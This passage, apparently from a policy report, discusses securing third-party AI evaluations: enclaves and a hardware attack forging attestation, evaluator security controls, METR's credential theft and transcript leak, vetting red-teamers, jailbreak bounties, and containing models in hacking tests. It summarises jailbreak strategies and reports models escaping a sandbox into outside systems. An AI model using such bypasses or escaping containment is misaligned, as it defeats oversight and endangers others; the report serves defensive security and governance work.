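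Computing speed is a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review, which *Double Blind Evals* identifies as the main bottleneck. *INTCC* (2026) describes a system for interactive work in enclaves whose design added 0.9 per cent to the time needed to fine-tune a model with 6.9 billion weights, and 6 to 17 per cent to the time for common data-analysis tasks. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards, which could shorten the negotiations.

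*Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source language model inside the enclave to do the auditing. This auditor could investigate unexpected findings without revealing the developer's secrets to anyone outside. But both sides would have to trust its judgement, and text in the material it reviews could manipulate it. A human expert would probably still do better on unfamiliar problems.

#### Results that carry secrets out

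A limit on outgoing data protects the weights well. At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes, so a thief limited to 100 megabytes a day would need about 20 years to extract it. But Lù and Reddy copied a web-browsing skill using roughly 31 megabytes of answers, which could leave under the same limit in less than eight hours. Returning only an overall score would prevent this, but the evaluator would have no answers to examine. AVERI's own staff graded the answers, so the transcripts had to leave the enclave.

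Hidden questions also make misuse of an account harder to spot, as do the limited logs that Calder agreed to. *Auditor in a box* suggests a compromise in which a developer may monitor for agreed dangers and can prove that it looks for nothing else. Such monitoring would help only with misuse that the two sides had anticipated.

#### Attacks on the hardware

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Because the processor's encryption turns repeated data into repeated scrambled text, they could match the patterns and extract the secret key used to vouch for an Intel machine. They could then forge attestation reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

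The attacker needs physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD consider outside the protection they offer. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. It therefore matters who hosts the server. If Fenwick hosted the enclave, it could forge a report and persuade Calder to send its weights to an unprotected machine, while if Calder hosted it, Calder could use the same attack to read Fenwick's questions.

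In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chipmaker would have to collude to betray a user, but here the cloud company was the other party to the test. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Its questions were still safer than with plain API access, because an ordinary log would no longer expose them. To see them, Google would have needed a deliberate attack or a leak in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. A neutral cloud company would have strengthened the arrangement, but both sides would still need ordinary security around the enclave. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that this technology cannot secure an entire system on its own.

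#### Is it the model the public gets?

A developer has a commercial reason to give testers a cautious model and customers a less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest labelling each version with an arbitrary identifier, which would let people compare tests without revealing anything about the model. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could still put the same identifier on two different models.

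Schnabl and colleagues use hashes instead. After a test, their enclave publishes a signed record that links the result to a hash of the model. When a customer sends a question, a second enclave runs the model it has loaded only if the hash matches. The customer receives a signed statement along with the answer. This requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves, which looks practical at the overhead Pour Demain measured for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* already sets out principles for designing such a service. The published account of the Gemini pilot describes no check of this kind, so readers have only Google's word that customers were using the same weights.

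Matching hashes is also a strict test, because any update to the weights changes the hash. Every update would therefore need a new evaluation or an argument that the old one still applies. Even with the same weights, a model can behave differently if the developer changes its filters or standing instructions. The most informative tests also often use a version with its safeguards off, which may have different weights from the public version by design. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this with their method for compressed models, in which an enclave performs the compression and signs a record linking the two versions. A developer could do the same for safety training, but the record would show only how one version came from the other, not whether the two behave alike. In the paper's tests, the compressed Llama scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full version scored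 58.9 per cent, with compression causing part of the gap.

Fenwick has a cheaper check that needs no enclave. It can set aside some harmless questions, put them to the public model after launch, and compare the scores with those of the version it tested. A large gap would give Fenwick reason to ask Calder what changed. A developer that recognised the questions could send them to the tested version, so Fenwick would do better to submit them through an ordinary customer's account.

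## Security requirements for evaluation organisations

Even if Calder keeps the weights on its own servers, Fenwick still holds logins to an unreleased model, transcripts of its output, and some knowledge of how Calder built it. Calder has to decide whether Fenwick can protect all this, and the industry has no agreed standard for that decision.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI developers that belong to the Forum use outside assessors. It lists "security readiness" among the elements of an effective assessment. The Forum says assessors should follow strict data-handling rules, honour confidentiality agreements and control who sees sensitive material, and should show that they can do so before they get access. Developers should share only the minimum information a test needs. The Forum also expects assessors to give "sufficient security guarantees",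 particularly when they test a model with fewer safeguards than the public version.

The Forum doesn't define what counts as a sufficient guarantee. It presents the report as an account of current practice because no prescribed standards existed. An evaluator could therefore satisfy one developer's requirements and fail another's with the same staff and laptops. Nine months later, Hurel and colleagues still found no shared international standard, but proposed a list of controls.

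### The controls in the order an evaluator meets them

Hurel and colleagues arrange their controls by risk, so data deletion is listed under model theft and hardware keys under credential compromise. This table lists the main controls in the order Fenwick would encounter them.

| Stage | Developer's duty | Shared duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Approve only what the test needs | Assess the evaluator's security; vet and train its staff; agree security standards |
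| During the test | Multifactor login, hardware keys, least privilege, narrowly limited API access; review patterns in the queries | Log and review sessions; watch for unusual activity |
| Storing results | Secure environments and tools that detect data leaving them | Rules for storing, moving and keeping transcripts; destruction of data |
| When something happens | None listed | Report breaches; report dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours |
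| At the end | Credentials that expire automatically | Closing checklists; searches for dormant accounts |

The original table has 21 groups of controls, three for each of seven risks. Hurel and colleagues assign eight groups to the developer, 13 to both parties jointly and none to the evaluator alone, though their summary mentions that possibility. Several of the joint duties clearly belong to the evaluator. Calder can't encrypt Fenwick's laptops or notice that one of Fenwick's employees has resigned. If a contract calls such duties shared, each side may assume the other has dealt with them, so naming one responsible person for each duty would be safer.

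#### The check before access

Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's "security posture", meaning its defences as a whole. An outside auditor's report can supply some of the evidence, and METR has one under SOC 2, an American accounting standard.

In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, an auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) gives a favourable opinion on the organisation's controls as of 1 August 2025. These controls included background checks, encrypted storage, a segmented network and quarterly access reviews.

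The audit is useful evidence that METR designed a sensible system, but weaker evidence that staff followed it every day, because the auditor's opinion applies only if the controls operated effectively. The audit covered METR's main evaluation platform but not its developers' experimental environments, and it used the standard's security criteria but not the separate criteria for confidentiality. Before relying on a certificate, Calder would need to check that it covered the machines Fenwick planned to use.

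#### Logins and least privilege

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it or see its outputs. METR gives the model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and makes a private copy of its evaluation code for that project. Staff use the code name even with colleagues who know which model it is.

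METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, the standard behind hardware security keys. Each key contains a secret that never leaves it. When someone logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key returns a signature tied to both the challenge and the site's address. An attacker can reuse a password stolen through a fake login page, but a signature collected there won't work on the real site because the addresses differ.

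Hardware keys don't protect automated programs, because nobody can touch a key for each of the thousands of requests a test may send overnight. These programs use API keys instead, which are strings of characters that work for anyone who copies them. In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an application largely written by AI. A flaw in the application silently turned off the login check. The attacker probably found the site by looking through lists of newly registered web addresses, then asked an agent to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of access to public models.

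METR didn't notice because it often ran large tests that produced strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no growing bill to alert it, and keys of this kind had no spending limit. Least privilege did limit the damage, since the researcher had no access to unreleased models. METR already had its SOC 2 report, but the audited platform didn't include the researcher's server. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on other people's machines and added spending alerts where it can.

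#### Transcripts

Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for storing, transferring and retaining a model's outputs, and contracts that require the outputs to be destroyed eventually. They don't suggest a retention period. METR says the methods it has used for sensitive data include keeping it only for a short time and encrypting it so that only authorised computers can decrypt it. On its evaluation platform, researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to use.

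These rules work only if staff know which transcripts are sensitive. METR sorts its data into four categories:

- published material;
- unpublished results from public models;
- outputs from unreleased models, and models' hidden reasoning;
- highly sensitive information, such as training methods and release dates.

It also treats a public model as sensitive once the developer has disabled its safeguards.

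The database behind METR's public website for viewing transcripts was supposed to exclude material from sensitive models, but in the spring of 2026 someone included some by accident. A bug in the website also let outsiders reach unpublished data. In early May, hackers were probing METR's systems with AI agents, trying passwords and attempting to phish its staff. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried the vulnerable part of the website in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid them a reward.

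METR's account is more reliable about the mistakes than about their consequences. METR had little reason to invent an embarrassing error, but its conclusion that nobody read the sensitive transcripts depends on its records of what the hackers tried. Calif, a security consultant paid by METR, checked the findings on the March theft. Several AI companies also read the account before publication, which led to minor changes in wording.

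The May incident shows a weakness in contracts that only require deletion. If Fenwick copies some transcripts into another database and later deletes the originals, the copies survive. To delete those too, Fenwick would need to record each copy when it makes one. METR now runs its public websites in an environment separate from its internal systems, which should keep a fault in one from exposing the other.

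Hurel and colleagues also recommend a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. Calder and Fenwick would need to define such logging carefully, because an evaluator has to save a model's answers to grade them. A ban on training other models with the answers, or on passing them to anyone who might do so, would address the risk without preventing the evaluation.

#### Reporting a breach

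Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require notice of breaches as well as dangerous capabilities. The deadline for reporting a breach normally runs from its discovery, so it would have achieved little during the three-week theft at METR. The evaluator's monitoring therefore matters as much as the deadline. METR feeds logs from most of its platforms into one system that checks for signs of a break-in, and it escalates alerts left unresolved after 12 hours. METR described this system a month before the theft, which apparently took place on a machine the system didn't cover.

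Evaluators may also hesitate to report a breach if they expect to lose access. Hurel and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith research, but this might not cover an evaluator that accidentally exposed a developer's secrets. Calder could promise not to end the relationship over a breach that Fenwick reported promptly, while keeping the right to suspend accounts until Fenwick fixed the problem. METR alerted the affected developer after the March theft and kept it informed.

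#### Expiry and closing accounts

METR's procedures give its operations staff three days to remove a former employee's access. Quarterly reviews should catch any accounts they miss, but those accounts could stay active for up to three months, so automatic expiry sets a firmer limit.

Even though Fenwick's accounts expire after four weeks, a tester who resigned after one week would keep access for another three unless Fenwick told Calder. Very short-lived API keys can interrupt a test that runs for days. Fenwick could use a program that renews them automatically, but a thief who controlled that program could renew them too. METR has shortened the lifetime of its credentials since the two incidents.

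### Could a small nonprofit hold the weights?

RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on the attackers each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly those of states, and Level 5 should stop those organisations' highest-priority operations.

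METR's published controls look roughly like Level 2, though this is an informal comparison, not a RAND rating. The March attacker seems to have been the kind of opportunist that Level 2 should stop. The May hackers were more persistent and closer to the criminals that Level 3 is meant to stop. Neither group reached METR's most sensitive data, but the incidents give little reason to think that an organisation of this size could protect model weights from a state's best hackers.

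Developers, like evaluators, may be unable to secure model weights. RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate protection would need investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. A small evaluator has some advantages over a developer. It has fewer employees who might steal the weights, and it could keep the weights on one machine with no internet connection because it doesn't serve millions of customers.

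Guarding that machine would be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes about five full-time employees once holidays are included. That is a sixth of a team of 30.

An extra copy also adds risk even if the evaluator is as secure as the developer. Suppose the developer and each evaluator have a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent. If one evaluator holds a copy, the chance of at least one theft is almost 4 per cent. If five do, it is about 11 per cent. A developer would need a strong reason to accept this added risk, since testers can do most deep tests on weights that stay on the developer's servers.

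Evaluators can't avoid holding some secrets. A later RAND report extends the security levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train. These are harder to protect than weights because people remember them and can reveal them in conversation or on a visible screen. METR's confidentiality policy warns staff about similar leaks through, for example, meeting titles on room-booking displays, poorly soundproofed rooms and bets on public prediction markets. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These precautions cost little, and RAND found that the measures for its lower levels were close to ordinary good industry practice, so a small team should be able to manage them.

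### What the controls would cost a team of 30

METR had about 30 staff at the time of its audit. The following costs for a team of that size are rough assumptions, not quoted prices. They apply to a case where each employee costs $250,000 a year and the weights stay with the developer.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Two hardware keys each, replaced every three years | $1,000 |
| Software for managing laptops, logins and logs | $60,000 |
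| Outside audit | $50,000 |
| Test break-in by hired experts | $30,000 |
| Security lead and security engineer | $500,000 |
| 2 per cent of everyone's time, for training and extra steps | $150,000 |
| Total | $791,000 |

That is a little over a tenth of the team's $7.5 million payroll. Most of the money goes to the two specialists, and this part of the estimate is realistic. After its two incidents, METR hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer.

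The burden is heavier for smaller teams because some costs barely shrink with team size. A group of six would still need an audit and a test break-in. If it also hired one specialist, its total security cost would be about $370,000, or a quarter of its payroll. A part-time consultant would save money, but then nobody would be watching the group's systems for most of the week.

### One standard or many separate checks

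With no common standard, each developer has to check each evaluator. If five developers work with ten evaluators, that makes 50 checks, many of which repeat the same questions in different words. A shared standard could replace most of these with ten, one per evaluator. It would also protect evaluators from arbitrary decisions. If an evaluator had met a published standard, a developer that wanted to exclude it for being critical would find it harder to cite vague security concerns.

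Evaluators have already agreed on some common rules. Transluce's *Governance* lists AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The European Union's AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

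A demanding security standard could leave only a few rich evaluators, or ones that depend on developers for money. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, expects rising security requirements to make access harder for outside evaluators, who already face tight limits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A developer could pay for an evaluator's security, but the evaluator would then have another reason not to offend the developer.

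The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar AI companies from owning or governing the evaluation organisations embedded with them, having other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. But a developer could still gain influence over an evaluation organisation by subsidising its security, even if the subsidy did not depend on the findings.

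Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 can't deal with a subtler pressure, evaluators' desire to be invited back by the developer. Expensive security would probably increase this pressure, because an organisation that has hired two specialists needs steady work to justify them. Charitable funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers but might not produce a varied field. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members already belong to one network of funders and staff, built largely on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

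These predictions concern a standard that doesn't yet exist, so there is no record of evaluators closing because of one. The cost estimates suggest that the worry is reasonable for very small teams. The harm would depend mainly on whether the standard required the same protection from every evaluator.

#### Tiers by level of access

A standard could set different requirements for different kinds of access. A team that queried public models might need only hardware keys, managed laptops and spending limits. A team with access to an unreleased model, or to a model without safeguards, would also need separate storage, continuous monitoring and an outside audit. Only an organisation that wanted to hold model weights would have to meet RAND's higher security levels. Hurel and colleagues already recommend varying access with the scope of the test and the evaluator's clearance.

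Tiered security works only if an evaluator keeps the systems for each tier separate. In March, a thief obtained a METR key, but METR's separation limited it to public models. In another incident, that separation failed and sensitive transcripts ended up in a database meant for ordinary ones. A tiered standard would therefore have to include checks on the separation between tiers as well as the defences within each.

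A drawback of security requirements is that they could limit small teams to public models. A biological weapons specialist with only five colleagues may still need to test a version without safeguards.

#### Shared facilities

Small teams could reach the higher tiers by sharing a secure site. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that AI researchers use SCIFs, the secure rooms in which American officials handle classified information, together with locked-down computers. An auditor's laptop would only display a remote system, which would do all the computing. Software would watch for unusual behaviour and could lock the laptop remotely. The proposal suggests that such sites could widen access, particularly for academics, by providing the computing power to test the largest models.

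Sharing a site would spread the fixed costs. If a site cost $2 million a year, which is again only an assumption, ten teams could use it for $200,000 each. That is less than the $370,000 a group of six would spend on its own security, but it is still a lot for a group that size. The group would also need some protection at its own office. A shared site would concentrate the risk, because a thief who broke in might find several developers' secrets. Developers would have to trust whoever ran it, and evaluators might have to wait for a room in the last week before a launch.

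#### Work on the developer's servers

If the transcripts and tools stay on the developer's machines, the evaluator has much less to protect. Hurel and colleagues' technical controls include "no-export environments", systems that a tester can use but can't copy data from. Fenwick would then need little beyond secure laptops, hardware keys and discreet staff. This is the cheapest option for a small team, and it gives the security work to the company that can best afford it.

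But this brings back the mutual privacy problem, because Fenwick's questions would be stored on Calder's machines. Fenwick would also need Calder's permission to look at its own evidence again. As a reasonable compromise, Fenwick could keep its scores, its notes and a small encrypted sample of transcripts, while Calder kept the rest for an agreed period. Fenwick should choose the sample itself, because otherwise Calder could leave out the transcripts that made its model look worst.

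## Vetting and confidentiality for individual red-teamers

A freelance red-teamer has no security team, no auditor's report and often no employer who would suffer from a leak. Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, would therefore have to assess the person directly. Real developers recruit freelancers in several ways, and the checks they run vary widely.

### How individuals get in

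OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts in 2022 to test GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent, so a single tester's notes can be dangerous in themselves.

The following year, OpenAI (2023) invited experts from around the world to apply to a standing Red Teaming Network. It wanted people with proven expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and it favoured a mix of backgrounds, countries and languages. Members might work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid members for time spent on projects, at a rate it didn't publish, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). It warned that a project could stay confidential indefinitely, though members could still publish their other research. Applications closed on 1 December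 2023.

Other testers come through an organisation that already works with the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists specialist red-teaming firms among the outsiders a developer can use. A freelancer hired by such a firm normally signs the firm's contract, which is rarely public, and the developer relies on the firm's vetting. Customers can also become testers. Nathan Labenz, who red-teamed GPT-4, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his video-advertising company got the model through a customer preview programme because its staff had a record of giving OpenAI useful feedback.

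In a bounty programme, the developer pays for results instead of time. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions. Applicants needed experience in AI security or a record of finding jailbreaks. Those selected tested safeguards that Anthropic hadn't yet deployed. The programme ran through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Anthropic said it was limiting the number of participants so it could respond to submissions quickly. Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a later round. It didn't say in either announcement what participants would sign or could publish.

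OpenAI has run similar contests for biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. For both, OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants, but did not publish its criteria.

The newest route depends on identity checks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February for people whose security work the model repeatedly refused to help with. By April, OpenAI was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on stricter account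 security from 1 June.

The programme is now called Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a hardware security key. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Applicants must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher can now get access to a successor to the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April.

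Both programmes mainly cover released models, but they are relevant to pre-release testing because they show how a developer might vet thousands of people before giving them a less restricted model.

| Programme | What the developer checks | What the person signs | Pay | What the person may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Expertise, conflicts of interest, background, location, languages | NDA, text not public | Project time, rate not public | Other research; the NDA covers project work |
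| Anthropic's invited bounties | Experience with AI security or jailbreaks | Not public | Up to $15,000, later $25,000 | Not public |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Criteria not public | NDA, text not public | Up to $25,000 | The NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Daybreak Blue | Identity, age, region, account security, intended use | OpenAI's usage and cyber abuse policies | None | Not stated |
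| Anthropic's Defense Access | Identity, security work, account security | Programme terms, not reproduced in the public guide | None | Not stated, but members may report software flaws they find |

Neither company publishes a nationality rule for individuals in these programmes, although Daybreak isn't available in every region. A person's employer matters mainly as a possible conflict of interest or as evidence of what they do.

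Excerpts that OpenAI published from its contracts with outside assessors suggest what an individual's NDA might contain, though the terms may differ. One version ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results from publicly available models. The biology bounties appear to be stricter. The NDA for the GPT-5 bounty covered every prompt and answer, even though the model had been public for 18 days when OpenAI opened applications.

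### Identity, skill and trustworthiness

"Vetting" can mean proving who someone is, proving they are good at the work, or finding evidence that they will behave well. A person can pass one of these checks and fail another.

#### Who is this?

A passport and a live selfie show that a real, named person applied. This helps a developer keep out people it has banned and stop one person from opening 20 accounts. It also gives the developer someone to hold responsible after a leak, which may deter testers from selling access.

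An identity check would not have prevented the Mistral leak, because the customer already knew the employee who uploaded the model. OpenAI likewise knew which artists it had admitted to the Sora programme. An identity check is also weak evidence of who is using the account a month later. Hardware keys keep thieves out of an account, but the owner can still log in and let a friend use the computer. Automated access is easier to share, so Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

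Identity checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and asked the account holders to reapply, but its notice didn't describe the fault or give the number of accounts.

#### Can they do the work?

Anthropic asks for much stronger evidence of skill at its middle tier, Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. A company's own red team can submit professional certificates in offensive security, published research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can cite a recent public credit for finding a software flaw.

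Checking testers' skill protects the quality of the test. If weak testers attack a model for a month and find nothing, the developer may wrongly conclude that its safeguards work. But a skill check does little to prevent leaks, and a skilled tester who turns dishonest can do more harm than a beginner. The group that reportedly used Mythos Preview to build simple websites might well have failed such a check, but they used a contractor's credentials instead of applying.

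#### Will they behave?

This is the hardest of the three to establish. A developer can look at references, criminal records, past handling of secrets and conflicts of interest. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires an organisation to confirm that it carries out background checks, so the employer does most of the checking. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) guide also listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including working mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access.

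A records check might catch a convicted fraudster who planned to resell an account, but it would probably miss a curious worker with a clean record. It would also have missed the Sora protesters, whose grievance arose from the programme itself.

Background checks also reject some honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply to Calder and ten of them would leak. If a check catches two of the ten and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else, Calder loses about 50 honest applicants to stop two leakers, and still lets in the other eight. These numbers are invented, but any check for a rare fault has this problem unless it is very accurate.

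Both companies therefore keep monitoring people after admitting them. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse. OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its identity and work checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards. A developer could also start new red-teamers on a well-protected model and offer them more sensitive work once they have a track record. That would give the developer better evidence of trustworthiness than a form does, but only if it started months before the model it most wanted tested was ready.

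### Strict vetting shrinks the pool

Red teaming works partly because different people notice different things. A team of American biologists, for example, is unlikely to notice that a model will write ethnic incitement in Amharic. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying a team by profession, education, age, gender, location and language, depending on the model. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and gave more weight to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outsiders can also supply knowledge of regional politics that the developer's staff lack.

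Some of the best attackers would fail an identity check or refuse to take one. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for breaking models' safeguards, claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release in June 2026. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) treated the bypass as real. According to *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (VPNCentral, 2026), Anthropic said the published examples didn't prove a jailbreak of its core safeguards. Anthropic would have been better off hearing the claim before launch, whoever is right.

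An intermediary could hold a tester's real name and give the developer only a pseudonym. Part of this arrangement already exists, since Persona, an outside company, collects and keeps the IDs and selfies for Anthropic's checks. But Anthropic sets the rules for using that data, so this would not reassure a tester who wanted to stay anonymous to Anthropic.

Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith under the rules of its separate bounty for security flaws. A researcher who has publicly attacked the company might not want to depend on that judgement, and legal protection for independent researchers is still limited. A ban on conflicts of interest could also exclude hostile critics if a developer read it broadly.

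#### What happened when Anthropic opened the door

Anthropic has tested similar safeguards with both selected and self-selected attackers. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous science. Anthropic first invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put an updated version online for a week and let anyone try. Of the 339 people who spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it, four got through all the questions, and one entry counted as a universal jailbreak.

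| | Invited bounty | Open demo |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The two tests differed in more than who could take part. The prototype refused many harmless questions, which probably made it harder to break, and the updated version was more permissive. The demo also had fewer questions and an automatic grader that showed attackers at once whether an answer was good enough. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more varied attackers from the effect of an easier target. It does show that experienced, invited testers can finish with a clean result shortly before strangers break a closely related system.

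Participants in the demo could leak little, because they attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an existing model, with its safeguards on. This suggests that a developer could reduce the conflict by letting a wide range of people, including pseudonymous ones, attack a protected model and reserving strict vetting for the version with safeguards off. But a developer can't run an open contest on an unannounced model without revealing that it exists. It could test new filters on an old model, as Anthropic did, but would miss weaknesses that come from the new model.

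### Why developers want silence

A developer has good reasons to keep red-teamers quiet. Criminals can use a jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and some of the model's answers about biology or chemistry remain dangerous even after the fix. A tester may also know about an unannounced product. OpenAI argues that NDAs allow it to share confidential information that testers need, and points out that it has published many red-teaming findings.

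The reasons for confidentiality last for different lengths of time. An unannounced product stops being secret at launch, and a jailbreak loses most of its value once the developer has blocked it. The recipe for a nerve agent should stay private permanently. A single clause covering all prompts, findings and communications with no published end date is simpler to enforce, but it stops testers from discussing things that no longer need protection.

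Anthropic's demo shows how much a company can safely disclose. Three days after the demo ended, Anthropic described the most successful strategies, which included putting requests into code and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Other developers could learn from these descriptions without anyone having to publish a working prompt. Anthropic later named the winners.

Broad NDAs can also delay fixes at other companies, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company. Someone who found such a flaw through OpenAI's biology bounty might not be free to do that, because the bounty's NDA covers all findings. The NDA may contain an exception, but OpenAI hasn't published its text.

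### Grievances that can lead to leaks

The Sora leak is the only one confirmed to have resulted from testers' resentment, and those testers were unpaid artists. Complaints from red-teamers and researchers are still worth a security team's attention, because some could give a tester a reason to leak.

Pay can be a grievance for red-teamers, because a bounty can attract thousands of hours of work and reward very few people. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winning entries in its open demo, or about $15 per hour of all participants' work, and everyone else got nothing. People who enter a public contest for fun may not mind. A specialist who spends weeks on an invited bounty and finds only a partial jailbreak is in a worse position. OpenAI pays for partial success only at its discretion, and the NDA still prevents the specialist from using the result to build a reputation. Paying for time,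 as OpenAI's network did, removes this grievance but costs the developer money even when testers find nothing.

The work can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts for social media companies. Red-teamers also have to help create the material, for instance by playing an abuser until the model responds, then document the result and start again. Many moderators sign NDAs, and developers often expect red-teamers to keep their findings confidential too. A freelancer who has no colleagues and can't describe the work to friends may have nobody to talk to about it.

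*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little research on how red teaming affects people psychologically. Most of the evidence for concern comes from other jobs. Doctors recognise repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder, and content moderators have sued their employers over it. The paper does not show that distressed red-teamers leak more often, but a tester who needs to talk about upsetting work may accidentally reveal details of an unreleased model. An NDA should therefore expressly allow testers to speak to a doctor or counsellor. OpenAI's network let members discuss general red-teaming practice with one another, which might also help.

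A tester may also believe that the company is ignoring a danger. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz describes taking his worries about GPT-4 to OpenAI's board in 2022 and learning that the board had not tried the model. He didn't tell the full story in public until November 2023 because, he explained, telling it earlier would have seemed like an attack on OpenAI. Another tester might have gone to a journalist. Calder could reduce that risk by naming someone outside the product team, such as a board member, whom red-teamers may contact without breaking their NDA. The contact would need to reply, since a tester who raises a serious concern and hears nothing has more reason to go public.

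## Keeping the model inside the test environment

A hacking test needs safeguards that protect other people from the model, in addition to the background checks, hardware keys and NDAs that protect the model from its testers. In a common form of the test, called capture the flag, the tester hides a secret on a simulated computer network and tells the model to break in and find it. This task gives the model a reason to attack any machine it can reach. The developer has usually turned off the filters that block cyberattacks, so little except the network can stop the model. If the simulated network connects to the real one, the model can reach other people's machines.

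Keeping the model on Calder's servers protects the weights but makes the model slightly harder to contain, because Fenwick's test machines then need at least one outside connection, to Calder's API.

In 2026, models under test reached outside systems for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm, left a network open by mistake. UK AISI opened one on purpose, but the models used it in ways AISI hadn't planned. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment and get into Hugging Face's systems.

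### Irregular's open network

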